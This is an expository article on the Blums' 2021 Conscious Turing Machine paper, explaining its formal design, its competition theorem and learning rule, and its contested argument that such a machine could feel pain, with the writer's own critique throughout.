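# The first Conscious Turing Machine paper: Manuel and Lenore Blum's "A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness" (2021)

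## The 2021 paper and the theory it formalises

The Conscious Turing Machine (CTM) is a small formal machine that the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum designed to study consciousness mathematically. It has one short-term memory, which holds a single item at a time, and a very large number of unconscious programs that compete to place an item there. The machine broadcasts the winning item to all the programs at once, and the Blums define its conscious awareness as the reception of that broadcast. They published the full definition in March 2021 in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021), where they set out to turn global workspace theory, a theory from cognitive science, into mathematics. They also argue there that such a machine could feel pain and pleasure rather than merely behave as if it did. A reworked account, the 2022 paper,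 followed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2022.

### The authors

Manuel Blum is one of the founders of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, and he won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 1995. His interest in consciousness began before that work. As an undergraduate at MIT he spent a year on Freud and then apprenticed himself to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who in 1943 had published a famous paper with the logician Walter Pitts treating nerve cells as logical devices. Blum wanted a mathematics of the mind, but according to the biographical note attached to Blum and Blum's paper, McCulloch and Pitts told him that consciousness was "verboten" and explained why. He wrote his thesis under Marvin Minsky and made his name in other subjects. In HLF's *Can a Machine be Conscious?*, a recorded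 lecture to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, he recalled that the ban was general and ended some time after 1980.

Lenore Blum, Manuel's wife, is a mathematician. With Mike Shub and Steve Smale, she developed a theory of computation over the real and complex numbers, whereas Turing's theory uses discrete symbols. Both Blums had therefore spent decades choosing definitions simple enough to prove things about, as the 2021 paper tries to do. Their son Avrim, a machine-learning theorist, is a co-author of a longer version, which was in preparation when the paper appeared.

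### Baars's theatre

The cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and he explains it using the metaphor of a theatre. Actors perform on a lit stage, which stands for working memory, the small store that holds a telephone number while a person looks for a pen. A huge audience of unconscious specialists sits in the dark, one for faces, another for speech, another for balance. The person is conscious of what happens on the stage, and the whole audience sees it.

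Manuel Blum's favourite illustration is the forgotten name. You meet a woman you know at a party and cannot remember what she is called. The question goes up on the stage and so reaches every specialist, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which of them has the answer. One may offer a first letter, another the place where you last met. You give up, and half an hour later the name comes to you, though you were unaware of the work that produced it. Blum unintentionally demonstrated this in the HLF lecture. He forgot the word for the part of the brain that handles fine movement, told the audience it would come to him in half an hour, and later interrupted a point about neuron counts to say that it was the cerebellum.

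The theory is attractive because it gives consciousness a function. It lets one of the brain's many specialists reach all the others, as if from a stage that everyone watches. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux have since developed a neural version and looked for its signature in the brain. But a picture of a theatre can't be run as a program. A program would have to specify how a specialist gets its contribution onto the stage when thousands of others are competing, how much the stage holds, and when the person becomes aware of the contribution. Baars's account is especially loose on the first of these, and the Blums call his competition for the stage "vague".

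### The example of Turing

The Blums look to the 1930s for a precedent. Mathematicians then could recognise a mechanical procedure when they saw one, but they could not prove that a problem had no such procedure, because nobody had defined the term. Alan Turing supplied a definition by describing a simple machine. It has a finite set of internal states and a tape, and at each step it reads one symbol, writes another, moves along the tape and changes state, according to a finite table. The design is impractical for a real computer, but it is simple enough that Turing could reason about every possible machine at once and show that none of them can solve certain problems. Theorists of Manuel Blum's generation then used the definition to divide the solvable problems into those with fast solutions and those that seem to have none.

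Blum and Blum want to do for consciousness what Turing did for computation, and say they want "simplicity not complexity". The parallel describes their method fairly but somewhat overstates their result. Turing's definition won general acceptance partly because Alonzo Church and others had reached quite different definitions that turned out to pick out exactly the same class of functions. Theories of consciousness have not converged like that. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, for example, assigns some consciousness to many physical systems that contain no stage and no audience.

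A questioner at the HLF lecture raised much the same worry, saying that consciousness and free will are too complicated to define so easily. Blum answered that computer scientists often take a term and define it. His example was the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true. Such proofs reveal plenty of information in the everyday sense, he said, yet the technical definition caught on and people prove theorems with it. That seems a good defence of stipulating a meaning, but it also implies that a stipulated definition must be justified by what follows from it. The 2021 paper contains one theorem and one corollary, both about the competition for the stage.

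Despite its name, the CTM works differently from an ordinary Turing machine. It has no tape or accepting state, and it runs for a fixed lifetime from time zero, with its sensors supplying input throughout, rather than taking an input, computing an answer and halting. Both machines are formally defined by seven components, but the Blums call this a coincidence. Each of the CTM's unconscious programs, the long-term memory (LTM) processors, is already a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. The interesting question is therefore what happens when so many capable processors have to share one narrow channel, rather than what the whole machine can compute.

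The Blums wanted the smallest machine that would still account for a wide range of conscious phenomena, and the CTM is not a model of the brain either. Every LTM processor competes for the stage, although the Blums know that much of the processing in people never does, including the stream of visual processing that guides movement. They leave out such details deliberately. Manuel Blum says that after a talk, a neuroscientist complained that his model lacked several kinds of memory, and her own graduate student explained to her that he wanted it simple. By contrast, Baars had worked with Stan Franklin on LIDA, a more elaborate computer model of the same theory.

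### Where the machine departs from Baars

The 2021 paper lists its differences from the theatre model one by one, and several of them matter a good deal.

The CTM omits the stage manager, or central executive, of Baars's theatre. Candidates compete for attention through many small local contests between pairs, and no part of the machine surveys them all and decides which deserves it. In support, the Blums quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that contents compete for influence and that no "Boss Neuron" governs the succession of our thoughts. This is the boldest of the simplifications, because theorists of mind tend to attribute whatever they cannot explain to an executive.

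The CTM also replaces the several actors in Baars's theatre with a single actor, always the same one, who reads out the latest winner's script. The script is a chunk, which consists of a short content that the Blums call a gist, its sender's address, the time and some numbers expressing its importance. Short-term memory (STM), the machine's stage, holds exactly one chunk, whereas psychologists traditionally put human capacity at about seven. The Blums want every processor to attend to the same small thing, and they point out that a stage with room for a chunk from every processor would not focus attention. They also wanted to see whether the theatre could work in such an extreme case. If a task needs several items in mind, the machine can retain them by cycling them through STM.

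In the CTM, sensors send their input to LTM processors, and LTM processors send commands to the limbs, without either passing through STM. Nothing seen or heard becomes conscious until a processor wins the competition with it. This makes blindsight easier to explain than it would be if the senses fed STM directly. People with this condition, usually after damage to the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing, yet they can cross a cluttered room without walking into things. On the Blums' account, the eyes still supply the vision processors, but a fault keeps those processors from getting anything up to STM. The broadcast therefore contains nothing visual, and the machine is not consciously aware that it can see. Meanwhile, the vision processors send information to a walking processor over a private link.

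The paper's main technical contribution is to replace Baars's undefined competition with an exact procedure. The Blums also place awareness after a chunk reaches the stage, rather than on the way there from the senses. The chunk in STM is the machine's conscious content, while conscious *awareness* is the reception of that chunk by all the LTM processors, one clock tick later. There is no inner spectator, and no single processor is conscious. One drawback of this account is that the CTM cannot distinguish attention from awareness, a distinction that some psychologists, including Michael Graziano, insist on.

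The remaining departures are mostly minor. The CTM treats working memory and short-term memory as the same thing. It drops two components of human memory that the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch identified, one for rehearsing words and one for holding images, and uses LTM processors to do some of their work. It may also use existing software, such as Google or the Go-playing program AlphaGo, through further processors. Moving awkward functions into LTM processors keeps short-term memory simple, but it complicates the question of how to judge the theory.

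### How the Blums ask to be judged

Blum and Blum offer three tests of whether their definitions and explanations are reasonable: how well these agree with commonly accepted intuitions about human consciousness, how wide a range of related concepts the model explains "easily and naturally", and how far it agrees with the scientific evidence. None of the tests concerns behaviour, and they hold that a machine's behaviour cannot settle whether it feels anything; one has to know how it works inside. They note that it is easy to build a machine that passes the mirror test for self-awareness without being self-aware.

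Intuition is the least rigorous of these standards, and the Blums partly concede this. Their argument about the feeling of consciousness relies on the vividness of dreams, and they tell readers who do not dream that the argument is not for them.

Explaining a wide range of phenomena is less demanding than it sounds. In a footnote the Blums report that, whatever property of consciousness they have wanted to explain, they have never had to alter the basic machine, because "it suffices to invoke an appropriate LTM processor". They count this as a strength, but it is at least as much a reason for caution, since an LTM processor can be any program, and a theory that can invoke any program will rarely lack an explanation. Their account of blindsight, for example, is neat, but they place the fault where they do because the symptom requires it.

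Scientific evidence should test the theory more strictly, and in places it could. The Blums observe that a thought reaches awareness only some ticks after a processor submits it, and they connect this with experiments in which people feel they have made a decision 300 milliseconds or more after unconscious processes have made it. But the theory doesn't specify how many milliseconds a tick lasts, so almost any delay would have fitted. Evidence could more easily contradict the definition of awareness as the reception of a broadcast by all processors. If researchers found that people were plainly aware of something their brains had not broadcast widely, adding another processor to the model would not save that definition.

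### Drafts, talks and versions

Manuel Blum spoke of a "conscious Turing machine" in the HLF lecture, before the CTM had a formal definition, and admitted that he had not managed to make it precise. That early model differs a good deal from the published one. Its stage was inside a central processing unit and held seven plus or minus two chunks, each of which was a pointer to a processor. One of the actors on the stage represented the self, which Blum then thought very important. In the 2021 model, processors in the audience represent the self instead.

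The first written description came from Jean-Louis Villecroze, whose *An introduction to Conscious Turing Machines with fizz* is dated 16 June 2019. He programmed a simplified machine that could memorise numbers and add up lists of them. The Blums had not yet published on the design, so he pieced it together from notes on talks and from emails with Manuel Blum. His stage, too, held about seven chunks and broadcast them all, but he noted that the Blums broadcast only one, the chunk with the highest weight. He also recorded a rule by which, among associated processors, the strongest chunk goes up carrying the sum of their weights, which looks like an early form of the summing in the published competition.

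By September 2020 the theory was nearly in its final form. In the abstract for her talk that month, *What Can Theoretical Computer Science Contribute to the Discussion of Consciousness?*, Lenore Blum promised precise definitions of the chunk, the competition and conscious awareness, in sentences that partly reappear in the paper. She also suggested that a machine based on the theory would be good at explaining its high-level decisions, because the chunk in STM either states an explanation or points to chunks that do.

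The Blums posted the preprint on 18 November 2020, and the open-access journal version, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2021), appeared in March 2021. In dblp's listing, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness, Volume 8* (2021), it is the first article in the first issue, on pages 1 to 42. The next article is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument for a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of artificial conscious experience.

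On 29 July 2021 the Blums posted the first draft of a second paper, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), whose title the 2022 paper shares. On 23 August they revised the preprint of the first paper. This revision, version 4, is five months later than the journal text, but it is easy to mistake for the journal article, and its opening footnote still describes the article as submitted for consideration. It also shows signs of cutting. Its table of contents lists an addendum with sections on illusions, dreams and free will, but the addendum is a single paragraph that refers readers to the July paper for those subjects. The bibliography still includes Boswell's life of Samuel Johnson and a well-known experiment on people who fail to notice a gorilla, neither of which the Blums cite in the text. An earlier version probably discussed all this at length.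 Quotations cited by journal page therefore need checking against the journal itself, and version 4 does not show that the Blums had nothing to say about free will in March 2021.

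## Building the machine and running one competition

Blum and Blum define the CTM as a list of seven components: short-term memory, the long-term memory processors, the Down-Tree, the Up-Tree, links, input maps and output maps. One clock drives all of them from tick 0, when the machine starts, to tick T, when it stops. A machine with four processors is small enough to run by hand and still shows most of what is interesting about the design.

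### The parts

STM stores only the current chunk. The N LTM processors do the computing, and each has a numerical address and programs that can change. N must be "large", which the Blums define as roughly equal to T, so the machine has about as many processors as there are ticks in its lifetime.

The Up-Tree joins the N processors to STM. It has a leaf in each processor and a root in STM, and every node that isn't a leaf has one or two children. All the leaves are the same number of levels, h, below the root. The shortest possible tree has two levels for four processors and 24 for about seventeen million. The Blums allow h to be as large as three times the base-2 logarithm of N. The Down-Tree, as described in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, has N edges that run straight from STM to the processors, so a broadcast takes one tick.

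Input maps turn sensor readings into gists in Brainish, the machine's inner language, and deliver them to particular processors. Output maps turn command gists from processors into instructions for a motor or a muscle. A command to move a leg may fail, and the machine can detect the failure only through its sensors.

At birth the machine has no links between processors, so one processor can reach another only by winning the competition for STM. Suppose processor A's question is broadcast, processor B's answer is broadcast, and A acknowledges that the answer was useful. If this happens often enough, a two-way link forms between A and B, and they can then exchange chunks directly. These exchanges bypass STM, so they are unconscious. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) gives the example of learning to ride a bicycle, which takes mostly conscious communication until the relevant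 links have formed. After that, riding takes hardly any conscious communication until an obstacle appears.

The number of links between two processors is proportional to the number of broadcast chunks from either one that the other has acknowledged as useful, so chunks sent over a link don't increase it. The 2021 definition doesn't specify the constant of proportionality or what counts as an acknowledgement, so anyone programming the machine has to decide both. The 2024 account drops acknowledgements and links the senders of any two successive broadcasts, which is much easier to program but also links processors that merely happened to win one after the other.

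### One tick at a node

A chunk has six parts: the sender's address, the time of submission, the gist, the weight, the intensity and the mood. The gist must be short, about two lines of English or the equivalent in Brainish. The sign of the weight marks the gist as good or bad news, and its size shows how much the gist matters. When a chunk is submitted, its intensity is the weight without its sign, and its mood is the weight. For example, a worried "what's her name?" with weight −5 enters the competition with intensity 5 and mood −5. Every processor submits a chunk at every tick, and a processor with nothing to report submits an empty gist with weight zero.

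A node then does three things in a single tick:

1. It computes a score for the chunk in each of its children, using the competition function f, and chooses one of the two chunks.
2. It copies the chosen chunk's address, time, gist and weight.
3. It adds up the two children's intensities and, separately, their moods, and attaches both sums to the copy.

The losing chunk's gist disappears, but its intensity and mood continue upwards in the winning chunk. The node has to do all of this in one tick, so f must be quick to compute and the chunk must be small.

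All levels of the tree work at the same time. Competitions that start on successive ticks climb the tree one level apart, so a new winner reaches STM on every tick. A winning chunk submitted at tick t reaches STM at tick t + h. The processors receive it at tick t + h + 1, which is when the machine becomes aware of it. In a tree of two levels, a winning chunk submitted at tick 10 reaches STM at tick 12, and the machine becomes aware of it at tick 13.

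The winner arrives with its original weight but with the summed intensity and mood of all N submissions, including those that lost in the first round. Dividing by N gives the averages. The Blums later use these sums in their account of pain, since the mood affects the weights that processors assign next and a high enough intensity interrupts every processor.

### Deterministic or probabilistic

The Blums describe two ways for a node to choose which chunk moves up. In the deterministic machine, the node picks the chunk with the higher score, or the one with the smaller address if the scores are tied. In the probabilistic machine, a coin-flip neuron picks between chunks with scores x and y, choosing the first with probability x/(x + y), or one half if both scores are zero.

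The Blums' own example shows that the deterministic rule can go wrong by making the winner depend on where the processors are placed. Four chunks, a, b, c and d, have weights 3, 3, 1 and 4, and the score is the intensity. If their processors are at the leaves in that order, a ties with b, wins on its address, and carries their combined intensity of 6 to the root. On the other side, d beats c and carries 5, so a wins although d has the largest weight. If b and c swap places, a beats c and carries 4, while d beats b and carries 7, so d wins.

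With coin-flip neurons, each chunk's chance of winning is the product of its chances at the two levels:

| Chunk | Weight | Order a, b, c, d | Order a, c, b, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3/6 × 6/11 = 3/11 | 3/4 × 4/11 = 3/11 |
| b | 3 | 3/6 × 6/11 = 3/11 | 3/7 × 7/11 = 3/11 |
| c | 1 | 1/5 × 5/11 = 1/11 | 1/4 × 4/11 = 1/11 |
| d | 4 | 4/5 × 5/11 = 4/11 | 4/7 × 7/11 = 4/11 |

Each chunk's chance of winning the competition is its weight divided by the total weight, 11. The seating changes the intermediate fractions but not this final chance.

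The Blums prefer the probabilistic machine, partly because of this independence from seating. This is a weaker argument against determinism than it looks, because d would win in every seating if the deterministic machine scored chunks by the size of their original weights, which don't change on the way up. Seating affects the winner in the example because the machine compares sums that include other processors' contributions and then lets one side win with certainty.

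The Blums' better reason for using coin flips is that a deterministic competition shuts out weak chunks. If the four processors keep resubmitting the same chunks, the same one wins every time, but people are generally conscious of some context and background. With coin flips, even c wins on about one tick in eleven. The Blums conclude that background chunks "lurk constantly in consciousness", which is optimistic for a full-sized machine. Such a machine has about T processors and makes about T broadcasts in its lifetime, so the average processor gets about one. The background could be constantly present only if a great many processors reported on it, or if most of the others usually submitted empty chunks.

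### The theorem and its proof

The 2021 paper's one theorem generalises the table to any additive competition function, meaning one for which a node's score always equals the sum of its children's scores. For such a function, a processor's probability of winning is its chunk's score divided by the total score of all N chunks. The Blums work through one example, with scores of 1, 3, 2 and 4, and give the proof as "Self-evident from the example", but the theorem does need a short argument.

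Follow one processor's chunk up the tree. Let S₀ be its own score, S₁ the total of the submitted scores beneath the first node above it, S₂ the total beneath the next, and so on to Sₕ, the total for the whole machine. Because f is additive, the chunk at any node scores the total of the submitted scores beneath that node, whichever chunk happened to win there. The coin flips lower down therefore can't alter the odds higher up. At the first node our chunk goes up with probability S₀/S₁. If it does, it enters the next contest with score S₁ out of a combined S₂, and so goes up again with probability S₁/S₂. The flips at different nodes are independent, so the probability of winning them all is

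S₀/S₁ × S₁/S₂ × … × Sₕ₋₁/Sₕ = S₀/Sₕ.

Every total except the first and the last cancels, and those two don't depend on how the chunks are arranged. A node with only one child contributes a factor of 1, which doesn't change the product. The formula needs at least one chunk with a positive score. At tick 0 all the chunks are empty, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, although the theorem as stated includes that tick.

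The arrangement of the processors doesn't affect a chunk's probability of reaching STM, but it can change the sequence of broadcasts, which is random, even if the coin flips come out the same. Blum and Blum's corollary gets the first point right but wrongly treats it as equivalent to the claim that the arrangement "has no effect on the sequence of broadcasts". Suppose each neuron draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks its left child if the draw is below that child's probability. If the draws are 0.6 at the left neuron, 0.5 at the right neuron and 0.5 at the root, b wins when the order is a, b, c, d, and d wins when the order is a, c, b, d.

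The seating does not change the probability of each possible sequence, provided that every competition has a positive total score. This is all the design requires, because no processor is then at a disadvantage because of its position. Blum and Blum repeated the slip in 2024, writing that the winning chunk itself is independent of the processor's location.

### Choosing the score

The simplest additive function is the intensity. The Blums also allow intensity plus c times mood, for any constant c between −1 and 1, which sets the machine's temperament. With c = ½, a chunk of weight +4 scores 6 and a chunk of weight −4 scores 2, so the positive chunk is three times as likely to reach STM. A negative c favors negative chunks. Mood alone can't be the function, because scores can't be negative.

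To show why additivity matters, the question-and-answer section of *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* gives two functions that fail. One is the size of the mood, |mood|. Take four chunks with weights +100, −100, 1 and 2, in that order. The winner of the first pair has a mood of 100 − 100 = 0, so its score at the root is zero and it is certain to lose to a chunk whose weight is 1 or 2. The Blums compare this to spotting a ten-dollar bill just before someone else picks it up, and being conscious of neither the pleasure nor the disappointment. The chances depend on the order of the processors. If the second and third change places, the +100 chunk wins about 50% of the time and the −100 chunk about 48%.

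The size of the weight, |weight|, also fails as a score in the probabilistic machine. If a machine has eight processors, the left half of the tree could hold four equally heavy chunks and the right half one more of the same weight, with the other three chunks negligible. The heavy chunk on the right faces no serious competition until the root, where it meets a single chunk from the left with the same score and wins half the time. The four on the left each win an eighth of the time. In a machine of ten million processors with the whole left half heavy, the lone heavy chunk on the right would still win about half the time, and each of the others about once in ten million competitions. If the score were intensity, the chunk from the left would reach the root with the combined intensity of its whole side, and each of the five heavy chunks in the eight-processor machine would win a fifth of the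 time.

This is why a chunk needs an intensity as well as a weight, even though the intensity can look redundant when a processor submits the chunk. The Blums report that every non-additive function they tried went badly wrong. That is good evidence for choosing an additive one, though they don't prove that every alternative must fail. An additive function also doesn't correct inaccurate weights, so a processor that assigns too much weight to everything it submits will get more than its share of broadcasts.

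### Learning from mistakes

Correcting such processors is the job of the Sleeping Experts Algorithm, which runs separately in each one. The processor keeps a record of every chunk it has submitted. When it later learns whether a submission was right, and whether the chunk that reached STM from the same competition was right, it applies this rule:

- If the chunk in STM was right, it does nothing.
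- If the chunk in STM was wrong and its own was right, it multiplies its strength, the factor that sets the intensities it assigns, by 3/2.
- If both were wrong, it corrects the error as far as it can and multiplies its strength by 1/2.

Each submission counts only once. A processor whose chunk was wrong but differed from the one in STM may reduce its strength by less, or not at all. The rule suits assertions better than other gists, because a question or a pain can't be right or wrong in the same way.

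The Blums say they chose 3/2 and 1/2 so that equal numbers of increases and decreases leave the average weight unchanged. This holds for two processors of equal weight when one is increased and the other decreased. But a single processor that is increased once and decreased once ends at three quarters of its original weight, and after ten of each it has less than 6% left.

*Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Avrim Blum, 1997) used the same factors in a program that predicted the details of meetings in people's calendars. Many small "specialists" voted on each meeting, and a specialist gained weight only if it was right when the program as a whole was wrong. Rewarding specialists for every correct prediction made the program worse, which gives some experimental support to the CTM's rule of making no adjustment when it is right. The program predicted the location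 of one user's meetings correctly 75% of the time, against 64% for the existing system.

Blum also proved that the program makes at most 2r log₃⸝₂(3n) mistakes if r of the specialists are infallible, at least one of those makes a prediction on every example, and no more than n specialists predict at once. The proof doesn't cover the CTM, which isn't guaranteed to have infallible processors and picks its winner by lottery instead of by vote. Replacing the vote with a weighted lottery made no significant difference to Blum's calendar results. That is encouraging, but the 2021 paper's claim that processors will eventually be neither too assertive nor too timid is still unproven for the CTM.

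The Blums illustrate the rule with English spelling. One processor knows "i before e except after c", and another knows only that "caffeine" is an exception. Suppose that the general rule starts with strength 8 and the exception with strength 2, and that nothing else competes when the word comes up. Each time the misspelling reaches STM, the general rule halves its strength and the exception multiplies its own by 3/2:

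| Errors so far | General rule | Exception | Chance of correct spelling, probabilistic machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 3 | 1 | 6.75 | 87% |

After two errors the exception is stronger, and in the deterministic machine it wins every time. This matches the Blums' statement that the CTM stops making mistakes on "caffeine". The probabilistic machine, which they regard as the better model, still gets the word wrong 31% of the time at that point. Each further error triples the odds in favour of the correct spelling, so mistakes become rare, though still possible.

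Meanwhile the general rule has lost three quarters of its strength for every word, including those it spells correctly. If a faulty processor with strength 2 proposes "beleive", the general rule now beats it only half the time, down from 80% originally. The rule regains strength when the misspelling wins, because the rule was right and STM was wrong. Two such errors raise its strength from 2 to 4.5, equal to that of the exception, and the chance of spelling "caffeine" correctly falls back to 50%.

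## Judging the claim that the machine can feel

The competition determines which chunk the machine becomes aware of, but the Blums define "aware" to mean only that all the LTM processors have received the chunk. They treat whether it feels like anything to receive a chunk about a burnt hand as a separate question. They believe the CTM will have the feeling that it is conscious, but concede that they "cannot prove anything mathematically" without a definition of that feeling, which they do not have.

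The Blums are equally careful about emotions. They define happiness as a positive mood in the broadcast chunk, sadness as a negative one, and "energy/enthusiasm/confidence" as the summed intensity, but they add that these definitions are not an argument that the machine has the feelings. In looking for the missing definition, they have considered Tononi's integrated information theory. The CTM would have a positive score on phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, but they wonder whether that implies any feeling at all.

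The case for feeling is therefore an informal argument about the formal machine, and no theorem supports it.

### The argument

The Blums give several ingredients of the feeling of consciousness, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Processors exchange gists in Brainish, which can express sights, sounds, sensations and wordless thoughts.
2. Every processor receives the winning gist, including the few processors that matter most for the feeling of consciousness.
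3. One of these, the Inner Speech processor, extracts any speech from the broadcast and sends it to the same places that receive speech from outside. Others do the same for images and bodily sensations. A remembered face therefore arrives where a real one would, in almost the same form.
4. The processors continually make predictions, get feedback and correct themselves.
5. The Model-of-the-World processor maintains models of the surroundings and of the machine itself, and marks their parts as self, not-self or unknown. When it detects the machine thinking about its own consciousness, it labels the machine in those models "consciously aware".

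The Blums also require a minimal ability to think and plan, and the motivation to do so. They say no single processor can be conscious, because processors are just machines running algorithms. They propose that the CTM as a whole is conscious in the normal sense, partly because its Model-of-the-World processor represents it as conscious.

Dreams are the main evidence for the third step. A sleeper receives almost no input from the world and yet sees, hears and is frightened, so the brain's own gists must be enough to produce vivid experience. This is a good argument that experience does not depend on current input. But a dreamer's brain also produces experience when awake. Dreams therefore show that inner signals can replace outer ones in something that already feels, which leaves open whether the CTM can feel.

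The claim that the machine can feel depends mostly on Brainish, the least specified part of the machine. The 2021 definition limits the length of a gist but gives no vocabulary or grammar. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, the Blums say that Brainish words include gists for pains, which they describe as "the terribly unpleasant sensations of pains". If such a gist is itself an unpleasant sensation, the Blums have assumed what they set out to explain. If it is only a code for one, something else in the machine has to turn the code into a sensation, and the Blums do not say what.

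The label has a similar weakness, since any program can store the words "consciously aware" next to its own name. The Blums mean a much richer self-model, which the machine uses for planning and broadcasts to all its processors, but even a rich self-model can be wrong about its subject. Just before they conclude that the whole machine is conscious, they write, "From outside CTM, we see that something about CTM is conscious." They rule out the individual processors, which leaves the whole machine, but a sceptic would reject the premise that anything there is conscious.

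### The hard problem and pain asymbolia

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished in 1995 between the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how a brain tells stimuli apart or reports on its own states, and the hard problem of why any of this comes with experience. The Blums restate both as engineering problems. The easy one is to make a robot that simulates feelings, and the hard one is to make a robot that truly experiences them. Their hard problem is more concrete than Chalmers's but not quite the same, because engineers might build a feeling robot by luck and still not know why it felt anything.

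The Blums use pain asymbolia to show what simulation would leave out. People with this disorder can say where their pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns, but they do not suffer from it. The Blums distinguish two types. People with the first show no sign of pain and may giggle when pinched, while people with the second grimace and cry out but still do not suffer. The Blums say that today's robots are pain-asymbolic.

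The Blums want robots to feel pain partly so that robots can empathise with people, and partly because pain protects animals. They write that children born with pain asymbolia typically live no more than three years. They seem to have confused asymbolia, which usually follows brain damage later in life, with congenital insensitivity to pain, which is what children born without normal pain generally have.

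The second type of asymbolia is a demanding test because the pain behaviour is all present and only the suffering is missing. The asymbolic person is aware of her pain, so in CTM terms the pain chunk has reached STM and been broadcast to every processor. Broadcasting therefore can't explain the difference. Another possible explanation within the CTM, though the Blums don't spell it out, is the chunk's weight. The gist might describe a severe pain accurately while the weight stayed modest, so that the chunk reached STM now and then without dominating it. Links to the facial muscles could still produce the grimace. Suffering would then be whatever a large negative weight adds.

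### Five suggestions for pain

What it adds is the subject of the Blums' "five suggestions":

1. Extreme pain takes over STM. A chunk containing a "scream of pain" in Brainish is so intense that others can't compete unless they are comparably intense, and its negative weight sets every processor looking for relief. The face-recognition processor, for example, records which faces are present and whether they make the pain better or worse.
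2. Sudden extreme pain interrupts everything. The machine has a built-in positive number L, the interrupt constant. If a broadcast chunk has an intensity of L or more, every processor puts its current work aside and attends to the cause. Until the intensity drops below L, a processor may resume only work that it thinks will help.
3. Milder or chronic pain makes it harder for other chunks to reach STM, without shutting them out.
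4. Fear causes pain and makes it worse.
5. Pain and fear sustain each other. Concentrating on either one reduces it and lets the other take its place.

The Blums offer what they call "confirmation" for the first three. For extreme pain they quote two vivid descriptions, one from a blog post by the fiction editor Louise Harnby, who recalls being in agony "a couple of times", and one from William Fairchild's novel *The Poppy Factory*. For sudden pain they say that people remember exactly where they were when they tore a ligament, and cite a review of how autobiographical memory develops.

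The evidence on chronic pain is better. Ayres and Smith reported in 2014 that people who had been in pain for six months or more did significantly worse than pain-free people on tests of retention and transfer, even though their pain was mild. This finding fits the third suggestion, but it fits any other theory in which pain uses up a limited capacity to think. The Blums also cite an estimate that chronic pain costs the United States at least $560 billion, which is irrelevant to the mechanism.

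The Blums do not claim that the last two suggestions are confirmed. The sentence they quote on fear comes from a study protocol, which is a plan for research and has no results yet. They illustrate the vicious circle with a diagram from the website Co-Kinetic.

### Putting a pain through the competition

The machine's definition is exact enough to test the first two suggestions by calculation. Suppose a probabilistic CTM scores chunks by intensity, 1,000 processors each submit a chunk of intensity 1, and one more processor submits a pain of weight −100. By the theorem on shares of stage time, the pain wins about 9% of competitions. At ten ticks a second, the rate the Blums adopted in 2022, it would come to mind about once a second, which sounds more like a nagging ache than agony.

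| Weight of the pain | Share of STM, 1,000 other chunks | Share of STM, ten million other chunks |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 9% | 0.001% |
| −1,000 | 50% | 0.01% |
| −9,000 | 90% | 0.09% |
| −99,000 | 99% | 1% |

When the Blums compare the CTM to a brain, they have ten million processors in mind. In a machine of that size, a pain would need a weight of nearly minus one billion to stay in STM 99% of the time. The definition allows this, since a weight can be any real number, and the pain would need less if most other processors were inactive. But under the first suggestion they become more active, because each gives "correspondingly great weight" to reducing the pain. In a smaller machine, if the 1,000 other processors all submit ideas for relief with an intensity of 100, the original pain's share falls from 9% to 0.1%. The machine would then be thinking almost entirely about how to stop the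 pain. That is plausible, but it conflicts with the Blums' statement that nothing but the pain enters STM when it is sudden and extreme.

The deterministic machine has the reverse problem, because a trivial pain can take it over completely. If one processor in a full tree of 1,024 submits a pain of weight −2 and the others all submit chunks of intensity 1, the pain wins every competition, since its side of each contest always totals exactly one more than the other side.

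The interrupt fails for a different reason. A broadcast chunk's intensity is the sum over all processors, so in the first example it is 1,100 whichever chunk wins. If L is 1,000, the interrupt fires on every tick, and on ten ticks out of eleven the processors stop work to attend to a gist unrelated to the pain. It would also have fired before the injury, since the ordinary chunks alone total 1,000. Setting L at 1,050 would prevent that, but a pleasure of +100 would still trigger the interrupt, and so would a 10% rise in every processor's intensity. This sum is also the machine's enthusiasm by definition, so a highly enthusiastic CTM would be interrupted just like an injured one.

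One fix would be to compare L with the winning chunk's original weight and interrupt only if that weight is negative. Only pain would then set off the alarm. But the alarm would have to wait until the pain's chunk won, which takes eleven competitions on average in this example, whereas the Blums describe the shock of a torn ligament as instantaneous.

The Blums' sample competition function, intensity plus half of mood, also puts pain at a disadvantage. A pain of −10 scores 5 and a pleasure of +10 scores 15, so the pain would need a weight of −30 to match the pleasure. Yet a footnote to the Blums' discussion of pain quotes the observation that even small amounts of it "shout over everything else". Subtracting half the mood would reverse the advantage. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* also allows a machine that adds all of the mood. Every pain would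 then score zero and could reach STM only when no processor had anything positive to submit.

The machine's mood can also be misleading. If the 1,000 ordinary chunks in the first example each have a weight of +1, the pain of −100 still leaves a total mood of +900, so the machine is happy by definition. People can be cheerful with a toothache, but this sum would hide even a serious injury if the machine had enough positive chunks.

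Better numbers and rules would fix most of these faults. The machine would then reliably detect damage, interrupt its current task and look for help. In the Blums' own terms, that might still solve only the easy problem.

### Pleasure

Pleasure "hogs the stage" much as pain does, and the Blums look for the difference in what the machine tries to do about each. The CTM always tries to raise weights, from −2 to −1 as much as from +2 to +3, and it learns to treat whatever raises them as pleasure. A hungry baby discovers that milk relieves hunger and then wants milk for other pains too. Children seek pleasure to offset pain, but generally not the reverse. The Blums say that asymmetries like this explain why pleasure and pain feel different, though the difference they describe is one of behaviour. They also hypothesise that a system built to keep itself in balance will feel pleasure in pursuing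 that balance.

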